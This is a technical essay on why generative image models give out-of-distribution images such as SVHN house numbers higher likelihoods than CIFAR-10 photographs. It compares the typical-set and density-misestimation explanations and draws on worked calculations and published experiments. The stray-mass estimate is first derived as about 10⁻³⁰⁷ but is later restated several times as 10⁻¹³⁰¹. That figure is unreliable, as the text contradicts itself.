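The paper's example uses counts instead of pixels. Let P be uniform over a million items, each with probability 10⁻⁶, and let Q be uniform over ten thousand other items. Suppose a model moves 1% of the probability from the first group to the second. Each in-distribution item keeps 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The outside items split the remaining 0.01 equally, so each gets 10⁻⁶ and is more likely under the model than any item from P. Yet the log-likelihood of in-distribution data falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8256 (the paper truncates this to −13.8255).

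Call the misplaced probability the stray mass, ε. If P has N items and Q has n, each outside item is likelier than each in-distribution item when ε/n > (1 − ε)/N, which rearranges to

ε > n/(N + n)

The fewer outside items there are, the smaller the error has to be. The table keeps P at a million items.

| Outside items | Stray mass | Log-likelihood of in-distribution items |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | −13.8256 |
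| 1,000 | 0.1% | −13.8165 |
| 100 | 0.01% | −13.8156 |

If P instead has ten thousand items and Q has a million, the threshold rises to 99%. A model that bad would generate almost only outside items. The example therefore also explains why the 2018 failure occurs in only one direction, provided that there are far more CIFAR-10 photographs than house numbers.

Entropy also explains this asymmetry, and the two explanations are compatible here. In the identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use, the outside items' lead in log-likelihood equals the entropy difference, plus the divergence of P from the model, minus the divergence of Q from the model. With 1% stray mass, these terms are 4.605, 0.010 and 4.605 nats, which leaves a lead of 0.010. With a perfect model, the entropy difference would be the same, but the divergence of Q would be infinite and the outside items would rank last. When the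 supports are disjoint, a small model error can be enough to overrate a low-entropy distribution, but some error is necessary. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem derive their result for a Q with the same support as P, a case that Zhang and colleagues reject.

### How small the error can be for photographs

The example as it stands is too mild to reproduce the 2018 finding. Its outside items are only 1% more likely than the others, while SVHN images have log-likelihoods about 2,290 nats higher than in-distribution images. One in a hundred of the example's samples would also come from outside, and researchers would have noticed if that many of their models' samples were house numbers.

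Both problems disappear if the two supports differ enough in size. One reason to expect this, given by Zhang and colleagues, is that many more combinations of pixels make a textured pattern than a smooth one. At 32 × 32 pixels, for instance, there are about 17 million images of a single colour, but about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images altogether. CIFAR-10 photographs have varied textures and house numbers are mostly smooth, so the photographs plausibly occupy a far larger volume, though nobody has measured either volume.

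The bits per dimension that Nalisnick and colleagues published in 2018 allow a rough estimate of how little misplaced probability a model would need to find SVHN images as likely as their CIFAR-10 model did. A Glow trained on SVHN gave SVHN test images an average surprise of 2.057 bits per dimension, or 6,319 bits per image. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave the same images 2.389 bits per dimension, or 7,339 bits per image. Suppose a model samples from the true distribution of photographs, except that with probability ε it samples from the SVHN-trained Glow instead. If the two distributions have disjoint supports, the model's average surprise at an SVHN image is 6,319 + log₂(1/ε) bits. This equals the CIFAR-10 model's 7,339 bits when log₂(1/ε) is 1,020, so ε is about 10⁻³⁰⁷.

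A stray probability mass of about 10⁻¹³⁰¹ would be enough to give house numbers the same average likelihood as CIFAR-10 test photographs. This figure does not measure the stray mass of the real Glow, which may be much larger. But it shows that an error far too small to appear in any feasible number of samples could produce the average likelihoods that the DeepMind researchers observed.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, develop a continuous version of this argument. They start from the common hypothesis that images lie near thin surfaces, called manifolds, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. Unfamiliar images with simpler structure lie near a surface with fewer dimensions still. In their three-dimensional example, the model is a mixture of two distant Gaussians. The in-distribution one spreads widely,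 with standard deviation σ, in two directions and is very thin in the third, with standard deviation τ. The other spreads widely in one direction only, and the model gives it a tiny weight δ. The ratio of the two peak densities, outside to inside, is approximately

δσ/τ

With δ = 10⁻⁶, σ = 1 and τ = 10⁻⁷, the ratio is 10. The model would draw from the second Gaussian once in a million samples, yet its density there is ten times higher than at the first. Each direction in which a distribution is thin instead of wide multiplies its peak density by σ/τ, so a small difference in dimension can outweigh a very small probability. Kamkari and colleagues also assume that the two surfaces do not overlap. The true density on the outside surface would then be about zero, so their geometric explanation describes a form of misestimation.

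### What stray mass costs in training

Suppose that a model has stray mass ε but is otherwise right. Inside the support, its density is the true density multiplied by 1 − ε, so the log-likelihood of every in-distribution image falls by

−log(1 − ε)

This is also the smallest average loss possible for a model with that much stray mass, since errors inside the support can only add to it. For small ε, the loss is about ε nats. The last column of the table divides the loss by 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

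| Stray mass | Loss per image (nats) | Loss in bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.000005 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.0003 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.002 |

The last row comes from *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015), which describes a mixture that samples from a good image model 1% of the time and from white noise the other 99%. Nearly all its samples are worthless, but the log-likelihood it gives a real image is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, lower than the good model's. The paper notes that models of CIFAR-10 images can differ by thousands of nats. Even the small Glow in the 2018 experiments was 0.11 bits per dimension worse than the original, or about 234 nats per image, and the researchers who trained it still called it competitive.

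Removing stray mass would therefore barely improve the maximum likelihood objective. The objective evaluates the density only at the training images, so a high density on house numbers affects it only because the total probability must equal 1, which leaves slightly less for the photographs. With a stray mass of 10⁻³⁰⁷, the possible gain is 10⁻³⁰⁷ nats. The log-likelihood of a CIFAR-10 image is around −7,400 nats, and 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent changes smaller than about 0.0005 nats in a number of that size.

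Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove a more extreme version. Take any bounded density, a finite training set and a finite set of other images. They construct a second density that agrees with the first on every training image but is as high as one likes on the other images. The construction has three steps:

1. Draw a ball around each training image, small enough that all the balls together hold at most half the probability.
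2. Keep the density unchanged inside the balls and set it to zero everywhere else.
3. Put the probability this frees, which is at least half, into a tiny region around the other images.

The two densities have the same training likelihood, so maximizing it favors neither. But the second would give zero density to almost every new photograph, which would be obvious immediately from a check on held-out data. Small amounts of stray probability mass are a more serious problem because they barely change either the training or the held-out likelihood.

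If the objective does not determine where the stray mass goes, the architecture might, as Kirichenko and colleagues suggest. A flow gives an image a high likelihood when its coupling layers can accurately predict one half of the pixel values from the other. In most images, neighbouring pixels have similar colours, so a layer can predict a pixel from its neighbours whatever the image shows. Flows therefore learn a rule that works for nearly any structured image, and especially well for smooth ones such as house numbers, which have large patches of one colour. All models of the same design would share this error, so training five Glows from different starting weights would not remove it.

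Fitting the model more accurately may not help if images lie on a thin surface. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) explains that a model can then maximize the likelihood by raising its density without limit along the whole surface, while learning the wrong distribution on it.

### Typicality tests as a correction for errors

Zhang and colleagues use this account to reinterpret the success of typicality tests. Suppose a model's errors raise the likelihoods of unfamiliar images above the training average, while the likelihoods of new ordinary images are distributed like those of the training images. The likelihoods of the unfamiliar images will then be further from the average than those of ordinary images, so a test that measures this distance will flag them. On this explanation, the test corrects for a known fault of the model, and there is no need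 to assume that the true density is high for the unfamiliar images.

Density of states estimation can be interpreted similarly. If it used likelihood alone, it would flag images whose likelihoods were rare or absent among the training images, regardless of what caused those likelihoods.

The counting example shows that a typicality test used to correct for the model's error can get worse as the model improves. With 1% stray mass, all in-distribution items have the same log-likelihood, so their distance from the average is zero, and the outside items are 0.01 nats above it. Bishop's rule has an AUROC of 0 and the typicality test has an AUROC of 1. If the stray mass falls slightly, to 0.9901%, the two groups have equal likelihoods and both tests drop to chance. With any less stray mass, the outside items become less likely than the in-distribution items and both tests are perfect, so the typicality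 test is no longer needed.

Unfamiliar images will be further from the average likelihood only if the error in the model's density shifts their likelihoods by more than those of ordinary images vary. The shift was not that large for many of the CIFAR-10 photographs that Bomatter and colleagues compared with house numbers.

The good results of typicality tests also do not favour either explanation, since both predict that a test will catch images of house numbers if their likelihood is unusually high under the fitted model. The explanations differ about what happens as the model approaches the true density. If misestimation is the cause, Bishop's rule should eventually start to work. But if a stray probability mass of 10⁻¹³⁰¹ is enough to make the rule fail, a model could improve enormously by every ordinary measure and the rule could still fail.

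### If the supports overlap

The typical set hypothesis requires the true distribution of photographs to give house numbers a positive density. Zhang and colleagues argue against this assumption by proving two consequences of it.

First, they state as a proposition that every test makes errors with positive probability if Q has a positive probability of producing an image inside the support of P. No test can determine for certain which distribution produced an image that both can produce. They conclude that perfectly distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN would then be impossible, which they find implausible.

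The proposition is correct for distributions with densities, but it does not establish how large the unavoidable error is. Suppose one in a billion of Q's samples fall inside the support of P. A test that flags everything outside that support never raises a false alarm and misses only those samples. The error can be tiny even when the supports coincide. The standard Gaussian and its narrower counterpart both have positive density everywhere, yet in 3,072 dimensions the best test would misclassify only about two samples in 100,000 from each. A benchmark of ten thousand images could not distinguish an error rate of one in a billion from zero, so the absence of visible errors is not evidence against overlap.

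The second consequence is that a wrong model, with a density proportional to p/q, can detect samples from Q better than the true density can. An invented case with three possible inputs shows the effect:

| Input | True probability p | Out-distribution q | Wrong model, proportional to p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Flagging inputs with low p gives an AUROC of 0.485, slightly worse than chance, because A is the most probable input under both distributions. Flagging inputs to which the wrong model assigns low probability gives 0.615, even though that model describes the data very poorly, giving A a probability of 0.19.

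This result is weak evidence against overlap, because the wrong model outperforms the true density only by using the out-distribution q, and it could do much worse against a different one. The result shows that the true density is not always the best score, which people who recommend typicality tests already believe. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to scores other than the density, but with the same limitation.

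Disjoint supports guarantee that a perfect detector exists, but a designer still has to find it from a finite sample of ordinary data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that in some settings, even with disjoint supports, no single algorithm can approach the lowest possible error for every distribution in a given class as its training sample grows. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) extends the negative result to a weaker, "non-uniform" standard of learnability. So although a perfect density would solve the problem when the supports are disjoint, it may not be learnable.

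### Whether the supports are disjoint

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their central assumption is "untestable". If none of the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 were a house number, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of drawing one is below about one in 20,000. We could not tell whether that probability is zero or 10⁻³⁰⁷.

The argument depends on whether the true probability of a house number is zero or just extremely small. If it is zero, the imaginary model that draws from the SVHN-trained Glow with probability 10⁻³⁰⁷ is wrong. But the same model would be perfect if the true distribution contained house numbers at exactly that rate. House numbers would then have a high true density, and Bishop's rule would fail even with a correctly estimated density, as the typical set hypothesis claims.

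A probability of exactly zero is also hard to defend if "the CIFAR-10 distribution" means whatever the collection process could have produced. Human labelers make mistakes, and a search for trucks could return a close-up of the number painted on one. Suppose one image in ten billion were an SVHN-style house number. By the same calculation as before, a perfect model of the process would give SVHN images about 2.07 bits per dimension, far fewer than the 3.464 that Glow gave to CIFAR-10 test photographs. Zhang and colleagues could reply that they mean an ideal distribution of correctly labelled photographs, but then disjointness is part of the definition, and the data cannot support or refute it.

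Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset would make the supports overlap, because that dataset's density would be positive for every possible image. They advise scepticism about complete disjointness because geometric intuition can fail badly in high dimensions. In their view, Zhang and colleagues conclude that misestimation is the cause because they assume from the start that the supports are disjoint.

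The noise argument is weaker than it looks, because a positive density can still be extremely low. Suppose a house number differs from the nearest photograph by 10 of the 255 brightness levels in each pixel value, and the noise has a standard deviation of one level. The log-density then falls by ½ × 3,072 × 10² = 153,600 nats between that photograph and the house number, so Bishop's rule would still rank the house number far below any genuine photograph. The rule fails only if the true density of house numbers is high, and overlap from a little noise does not make it high.

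The noise that researchers usually add in training doesn't make different images overlap. Pixel values are whole numbers, and a continuous density fitted directly to them can reach arbitrarily high likelihoods. As Theis and colleagues explain, the standard remedy is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each value. Each possible image then fills its own cube of side 1, and the cubes don't overlap.

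Another objection is that a normalizing flow cannot give any image a density of zero, because it maps the whole of image space invertibly to a Gaussian, whose density is positive everywhere. *Flows for simultaneous manifold learning and density estimation* (2020) says that a flow learns "a smeared-out version" of data confined to a thin surface. If the supports are disjoint, a flow must therefore misestimate some densities. But full support, like the noise, only makes the density of house numbers positive. The preference of flows for smooth images better explains why it is high.

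### The model's typical set

The last reply is that part of the dispute comes from a change of subject, because Nalisnick and colleagues wrote in 2019 about the fitted model's typical set, not the true distribution's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that the 2019 paper does not mention estimation error.

The typicality explanation can be true of the fitted model even if the model misestimates the density. The model gives house numbers a high density but almost no total probability, as happens in the counting example when the outside group is small enough. The disagreement matters mainly for deciding what to improve. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the architecture and the training objective so that models assign lower density outside the support, while the typical set hypothesis implies that Bishop's rule would fail even if those changes worked.

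The two sides also use different standards for a good model. Kim and Yoon attribute the failure to entropy and stress that it can occur when a model fits well, meaning that the divergence of P from the model is small. In the counting example that divergence is 0.01 nats, so the model fits well by their standard, but Zhang and colleagues present the example as a case of misestimation. Kim and Yoon also assume, "without loss of generality", that the divergence of Q from the model exists. This assumption loses some generality, because it excludes the perfect model of a distribution that could never produce a house number.

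## Experiments that bear on the two explanations

In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues still listed typical sets and estimation error as rival explanations for the failures of likelihood. The two explanations make different predictions in three situations.

| Situation | If house numbers truly have a high density | If their high density is a model error |
|---|---|---|
| We know the true density | Bishop's rule fails against simple outliers | Bishop's rule separates disjoint datasets perfectly |
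| The model improves | The failures persist | The failures disappear, though perhaps only at an accuracy that no model reaches |
| The representation changes | Detection can get better or worse, because density depends on the coordinates | Detection improves wherever the density is easier to learn |

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so researchers have used substitutes. Some have treated a trained model's density as the true one, and others have changed how they train a model or what it models.

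### Treating a model as the truth

For some generative models, we can both draw samples and compute the exact density, so a trained model can serve as a known true distribution. Zhang and colleagues used the original Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, as the true distribution P. They drew 40,000 images from it to train a second, smaller Glow and another 10,000 for testing. They stopped training after 50 epochs so that the second model would fit P poorly.

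On test samples from P, the true density averaged 3.45 bits per dimension and the second model 3.67. Because the true density is known, this difference is the divergence of P from the second model, about 470 nats per image. Yet Bishop's rule separated samples of P from CelebA faces slightly better with the second model (AUROC 0.98) than with the true density (0.96). The second model's poor fit lowered the likelihood of both groups, but more so for the faces.

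Zhang and colleagues argue that a wrong model can beat the true density when the supports overlap, and this is an example. But the gain is small, comes from one pair of models, and involves faces, on which Bishop's rule already worked well.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a one-dimensional example that involves no neural network. The training data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the outliers from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. With the exact density, Bishop's rule has an AUROC of 0.855, because it gives values below −2 high outlier scores even though almost all the outliers are above 0. Moving the model's mean away from the outliers, to −2, corrects this. The model then has a divergence of 2 nats from the true distribution, but its AUROC rises to 0.921, almost the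 best possible. But this correction requires knowing where the outliers are.

A test on house numbers would be more informative than one on faces, and Kamkari and colleagues came close to running it. Their flows and diffusion models almost always assigned lower likelihoods to their own samples than to real images, whether familiar or unfamiliar. Even models trained on MNIST digits, where Bishop's rule had seemed to work, assigned their own samples lower likelihoods than unfamiliar images.

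If we treat such a flow as the true distribution, there is no estimation error, because the samples come from the same density used to score them. Bishop's rule still fails, so its failure does not by itself prove that a density is wrong. This does not show that real photographs behave the same way, because the flow may have mistakenly learned to assign high density to house numbers when it was trained on photographs.

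The measurement is also direct evidence of misestimation, because a perfect model's samples would have the same distribution of likelihoods as real images. Kamkari and colleagues relay a possible reason: flows turn real images into codes that vary too little in some coordinates, while generated images come from codes that have the right variation by design. This agrees with the short codes that Choi and colleagues found in 2018. A code at radius 48, rather than the 55.4 typical of a Gaussian sample, has a log-density 384 nats higher, which adds 0.18 bits per dimension to the image's likelihood if the volume term stays the same.

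### An energy-based model and a known density

In earlier work, energy-based models gave house numbers a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs. In these models, a network outputs a log-density without the constant that would make the total probability 1. The result could be a sign that they estimate the density better, and Wang and colleagues tested that interpretation using a VAE as the true distribution.

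They trained the VAE on CIFAR-10, drew 80,000 images from it, and trained an energy-based model and a PixelCNN++ on those images. To make outliers, they set half of the VAE's 64 code coordinates to zero. This moves the codes closer to the centre of the Gaussian and raises their log-probability by 16 nats on average, or nearly three standard deviations. They approximated the VAE's own likelihood with a lower bound from 200 sampled codes, and it was also higher for the outliers.

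Both trained models also assigned higher likelihoods to the outliers. The energy-based model, however, underestimated the difference, so the two groups overlapped much more than they did under the true density. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a built-in tendency of the model, which affects its estimates more than the data do in regions with few samples.

So errors in a model's density estimates can improve its score on the usual benchmark. When Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of energy-based model on real CIFAR-10 images, Bishop's rule had an AUROC of 0.529 against SVHN. That is far above the values near 0.1 for flows, but it is not evidence that SVHN's house numbers truly have a lower density.

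The experiment does not test the misestimation account, because its outliers had a high true density. On that account, flows and autoregressive models assign too much density to images whose true density is low or zero. Wang and colleagues wanted to reverse the roles and train a PixelCNN++ on samples from the energy-based model, but could not because the usual ways of sampling from such models stop early and do not follow the model's density exactly.

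In Laine and Tomlin's experiments with Gaussian mixtures, another case with a known density, models placed probability where the true distribution had almost none, but these errors showed up in the models' samples.

### A Gaussian fitted to photographs

The multivariate Gaussian that Wang and colleagues fitted to images also showed the 2018 failure, although it has no coupling layers or other parts of a deep network. This is evidence against the explanation that such parts caused the failure. The table lists the Gaussian's AUROC values on all six pairs beside those of one-sided likelihood under their deep autoregressive models.

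| Training data | Out-of-distribution data | Deep model, one-sided | Gaussian, one-sided | Gaussian, two-sided | Gaussian, white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
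| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Bishop's rule succeeds and fails on the same pairs under both kinds of model. For the Gaussian we can see how this happens. Its log-density is a constant minus half of

D²(x) = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

where m is the mean training image and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training images. D² measures an image's deviation from the mean along 3,072 directions, each relative to how much the training images vary in it. Every direction contributes 1 on average for training images, including the many directions that correspond to fine detail. An image set with half the usual variance in a direction contributes only 0.5 there, if its mean is the same. House numbers are smooth, so they probably save a little in thousands of such directions and end up with a much higher density.

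Wang and colleagues prefer the typicality explanation. On this account, typical images lie in a shell, as samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian do, and images of house numbers lie inside it, so the two-sided test recovers much of the lost detection performance.

But the table also gives evidence that the Gaussian fits photographs poorly. The two-sided AUROC is 0.76, but it would be at least 0.96 if the log-densities of CIFAR-10 images were spread symmetrically around their median, as they very nearly would be for samples from a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 image has the higher log-density in only 2% of random pairs with an SVHN image, so under symmetry it could be as far below the median as the SVHN image is above it in at most another 2%. Many photographs must therefore have log-densities far below the median, which samples from the Gaussian would not.

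The photographs therefore do not lie in the thin shell that the typicality explanation requires. Under the misestimation explanation, the Gaussian and the deep models make the same error. They learn the correlations between nearby pixels and then assign too high a density to any image that is smoother than those correlations imply. The experiment cannot show whether a correct density would also fail.

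### Two estimates of the same entropy

Nalisnick and colleagues estimated the model's entropy from training images because images generated by the model gave worse results. With a perfect model, both sets would be draws from the same distribution, so the two averages of −log p would approach the same value. With an imperfect model p and a true distribution P, the average over training images approaches

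−E_P[log p(x)] = H[P] + KL(P‖p)

provided that the model has not overfitted, while the average over generated images approaches H[p]. A gap between the two that is too large to be chance or overfitting therefore means that the model is wrong.

The table gives the share of out-of-distribution batches that the test flagged with each estimate, for batches of M images.

| Glow trained on | Batches from | M | Training images | Generated images |
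|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 10 | 69% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 25 | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 2 | 78% | 29% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20% | 16% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 74% | 73% |

Generated images gave the better result in only one setting, MNIST batches of two under the FashionMNIST model. They also raised the false alarm rate for batches of 25 clothing images from 1% to 6%.

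The NotMNIST result shows how the wrong reference can make the test fail. The threshold is set using held-out clothing images, so it must be wide if their likelihoods are far from the average for generated images. Letters whose likelihoods clearly differ from those of clothing can then pass, as long as they are no further from that average than clothing is.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the poorer results mostly to the wider spread of the generated images' likelihoods. Whatever the reason, part of the test's success comes from replacing a property of the model with a measurement on real data. That supports Zhang and colleagues' view that the test corrects for errors in the model, but it does not establish that those errors cause the high likelihood of house numbers.

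Agreement between the two estimates would not show that a model is right either. For a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the training images, D² averages exactly 3,072 over those images, the same as over the Gaussian's own samples. The two estimates therefore agree perfectly, even though the Gaussian fits the images poorly.

### Whether better models detect better

If the misestimation account is right, Bishop's rule should work once a model is good enough. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on CelebA faces and found that those with higher likelihoods on faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. In a related test on features from an ImageNet classifier, detection improved steadily as they made a Gaussian mixture fit the training data worse. They also report that a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, failed to detect unfamiliar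 data.

The last result is the hardest to interpret because the researchers used the model's training loss. That loss measures how well the model predicts the noise added to an image, and it does not necessarily rank images in the same order as their likelihoods. The RealNVP result is more relevant and agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding that a small Glow model detected house numbers better than a larger one that generated better images.

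Neither result refutes the misestimation account, though, because a stray probability as small as 10⁻¹³⁰¹ could make Bishop's rule fail. This also makes the account very hard to test by building better models.

### Training a model to reject digits

A more direct approach is to test whether a model has to assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images to achieve a good fit. Zhang and colleagues trained ten PixelCNN++ models on FashionMNIST, five with the ordinary maximum likelihood objective and five with an objective that rewarded high likelihood for clothing and low likelihood for MNIST digits.

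| Training objective | Average log-likelihood of held-out clothing | AUROC of Bishop's rule against MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −1,550 nats | 0.097 |
| High for clothing, low for digits | −1,562 nats | 1.000 |

The loss of 12 nats is about 0.02 bits per pixel, and the averages for individual models already varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 6 or 7 nats. The same architecture can therefore represent a density that fits clothing almost as well but gives digits a low likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues had found the same for flows. Maximum likelihood training does not lead to that solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the combination of architecture and objective is responsible.

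Changing the architecture alone can also improve detection. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image, with fully connected ones. Detection improved on the difficult pairs of datasets, although the likelihoods of the training data got worse.

These results are strong evidence that the likelihood of digits under an ordinary model reflects the model's design and not anything it had to learn about clothing. They do not establish the true density of digits, which could be high even if digits were an extremely rare part of the true distribution. In that case, a model that wrongly excluded digits would not score measurably worse on held-out clothing.

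The method is also of limited use as a detector. The models had seen MNIST digits during training, so an AUROC of 1.000 against MNIST does not show how they would respond to letters or other data they were not trained to reject.

### Densities of features instead of pixels

The failures might be specific to pixels, where much of the likelihood depends on fine texture. Järve and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training a diffusion model on classifier features instead of pixels. They passed each image through a ResNet-18 classifier trained on the same dataset and kept the features from just before its final layer. They then computed the diffusion model's log-likelihoods for these features by following the path from data to noise.

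With CIFAR-10 as the training data, Bishop's rule reached an AUROC of 0.933 against SVHN and 0.865 against CIFAR-100. Morningstar and colleagues had measured 0.064 and 0.520 for a Glow model on pixels. Using features instead of pixels thus helped even with CIFAR-100, which typicality tests on pixel likelihoods barely separate from CIFAR-10. Against CIFAR-100, the best established detector in the comparison, which measures distance to the nearest training features, scored only slightly higher, at 0.897.

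Järve and colleagues also scored images by the density of the final noise vector, without the term for stretching and squeezing along the path. This raised the two figures slightly, to 0.939 and 0.885. This score is still one-sided, so the improvement does not come from flagging codes that are too close to the centre.

The researchers compared the diffusion model's likelihood with simpler density estimates on the same features. In the table, "near" refers to unfamiliar datasets that are more similar to the training data, and "far" refers to those that are less similar.

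| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Kernel density | Gaussian mixture | Single Gaussian | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.692 | 0.873 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.608 | 0.648 | 0.754 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.553 | 0.636 | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.553 | 0.751 | 0.672 | 0.794 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.507 | 0.649 | 0.709 | 0.522 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.508 | 0.658 | 0.772 | 0.638 |

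They conclude that better density estimators are better at detecting out-of-distribution data, except on ImageNet-200. The diffusion model is clearly better on the two CIFAR datasets. In one training run, its likelihoods for familiar and unfamiliar data were inseparable after 59 epochs but separate by the end, at 1,999 epochs. In the 2018 experiments on pixels, SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training.

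The results for the simpler estimators fit the conclusion less well. A mixture of Gaussians is normally more flexible than a single Gaussian, yet the single Gaussian did better in five of the six rows. On ImageNet-200, the single Gaussian also beat the diffusion model by a wide margin. Järve and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model was too small or needed more training for 200 classes, which would make this a case of misestimation, but they did not train a larger one to check.

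The misestimation account predicts the CIFAR results if features are easier to model than pixels. The results are also compatible with the typical set hypothesis, because the density of the features is a different quantity from the density of the pixels. Le Lan and Dinh showed that even an invertible change of coordinates can reverse a ranking by density. A classifier goes further, discarding much of the image and keeping what helps to separate the classes. It also learned from labels, which the pixel models did not have. So images of house numbers could have a high true density as pixels and a low one as features.

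### High density in regions of low dimension

Kamkari and colleagues also built a detector from their geometric account, which holds that simple images lie near surfaces with fewer dimensions. The detector uses the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of dimensions the surface has at a given image. A low value means that the surrounding region has little volume, and so perhaps little probability.

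For a flow, they estimate this dimension from the matrix of derivatives of the map from noise to image, by counting the directions in which a small change to the noise noticeably changes the image. They set the threshold for a noticeable change by matching the counts to a simpler estimate from neighbouring training images. For a diffusion model, they make many copies of the image, add a little noise to each, and find the directions in which the model would move the copies back towards the surface. The dimension is the number of pixel values minus the number of independent directions among these.

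Their detector flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high and its dimension is low. The next table compares the detector's AUROC values with those of likelihood alone. I is the AUROC from flagging low likelihood, and II is the AUROC from flagging high likelihood, which equals 1 minus I. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets.

| Training data | Out-of-distribution data | Flow, I | Flow, II | Flow, with dimension | Diffusion, I | Diffusion, II | Diffusion, with dimension |
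|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.760 | 0.912 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.915 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.609 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.640 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.013 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

The improvement over Bishop's rule is large, but Kamkari and colleagues calculate the AUROC in a way that exaggerates it. Their detector has two thresholds, and for each false alarm rate they use the pair that catches the most unfamiliar images. A designer could not choose that pair without having those images. A likelihood test with separate upper and lower cut-offs, chosen the same way, would do at least as well as the better of I and II. Measured against that, the dimension adds a lot only for MNIST under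 the diffusion model, and it adds almost nothing on SVHN.

Plotting likelihood against dimension better supports the geometric account. Under the flow trained on clothing, digits had higher likelihoods and lower dimensions than clothing, and the two groups separated clearly in the plot even though they overlapped on each measure alone. Kamkari and colleagues had predicted this pattern.

The pattern does not distinguish between the two explanations, because it describes the fitted density. If the true distribution gave digits a high density in a region of tiny volume, an accurate model would produce the same pattern.

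Like Zhang and colleagues, Kamkari and colleagues assume disjoint supports, but they reject poor model fit as the cause, citing the low likelihoods of generated images. Yet their own explanation is a form of misestimation, and the likelihood gap between generated and real images is also a sign of misestimation.

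## What these tests cannot detect

A perfect density model would settle the dispute over the 2018 finding, but each of these tests would still miss some out-of-distribution inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any fixed score computed on single inputs, even one that uses the exact density of the training data, there are other distributions on which the score does no better than random guessing.

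The proof constructs a distribution Q that the test cannot distinguish from P. It groups all inputs that have the same score. Q gives each group the same total probability as P does, but divides it differently among the inputs in the group. The score φ then has the same distribution under P and Q, so the test flags the same share of each at every threshold, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The construction only requires that different inputs share a score often enough, which is hard to avoid when one number summarizes 3,072 pixel values.

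### The sign-flipped Gaussian

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a standard Gaussian in two dimensions. To sample from Q, draw a point (x₁, x₂) from the Gaussian and flip the sign of x₂ if the two coordinates have different signs. Every point from Q then has two positive or two negative coordinates. The log-density under P is

log p(x) = −log 2π − ½(x₁² + x₂²)

and flipping a sign does not change it. Bishop's rule, the typicality test and the annulus check are all blind to Q. Larger batches do not help the entropy test, because the average log-density is the same too. A test for correlation would quickly notice the difference in a batch, since the coordinates of Q have a correlation of 2/π, or 0.64.

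For a single point, even the best test has an AUROC of only 0.75, because half of the Gaussian's own samples also have matching signs. The same blind spot is more serious in high dimensions. If 3,072 coordinates are divided into 1,536 pairs and Q makes the signs match in every pair, a sample from the Gaussian would do the same with a probability of only about 10⁻⁴⁶². Checking the signs would therefore detect Q almost perfectly from one input, while log p would still detect nothing.

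Adding statistics to a test changes which inputs it misses, but it still misses some. Signal in the Noise would probably detect the matching pairs if the paired coordinates were neighbours, because neighbouring coordinates would then be correlated. But suppose the coordinates come in groups of three, and the sign of one is flipped whenever the product of the three is negative. Each coordinate is still normally distributed and any two are still independent, so both of the method's statistics would behave almost as they do for ordinary noise.

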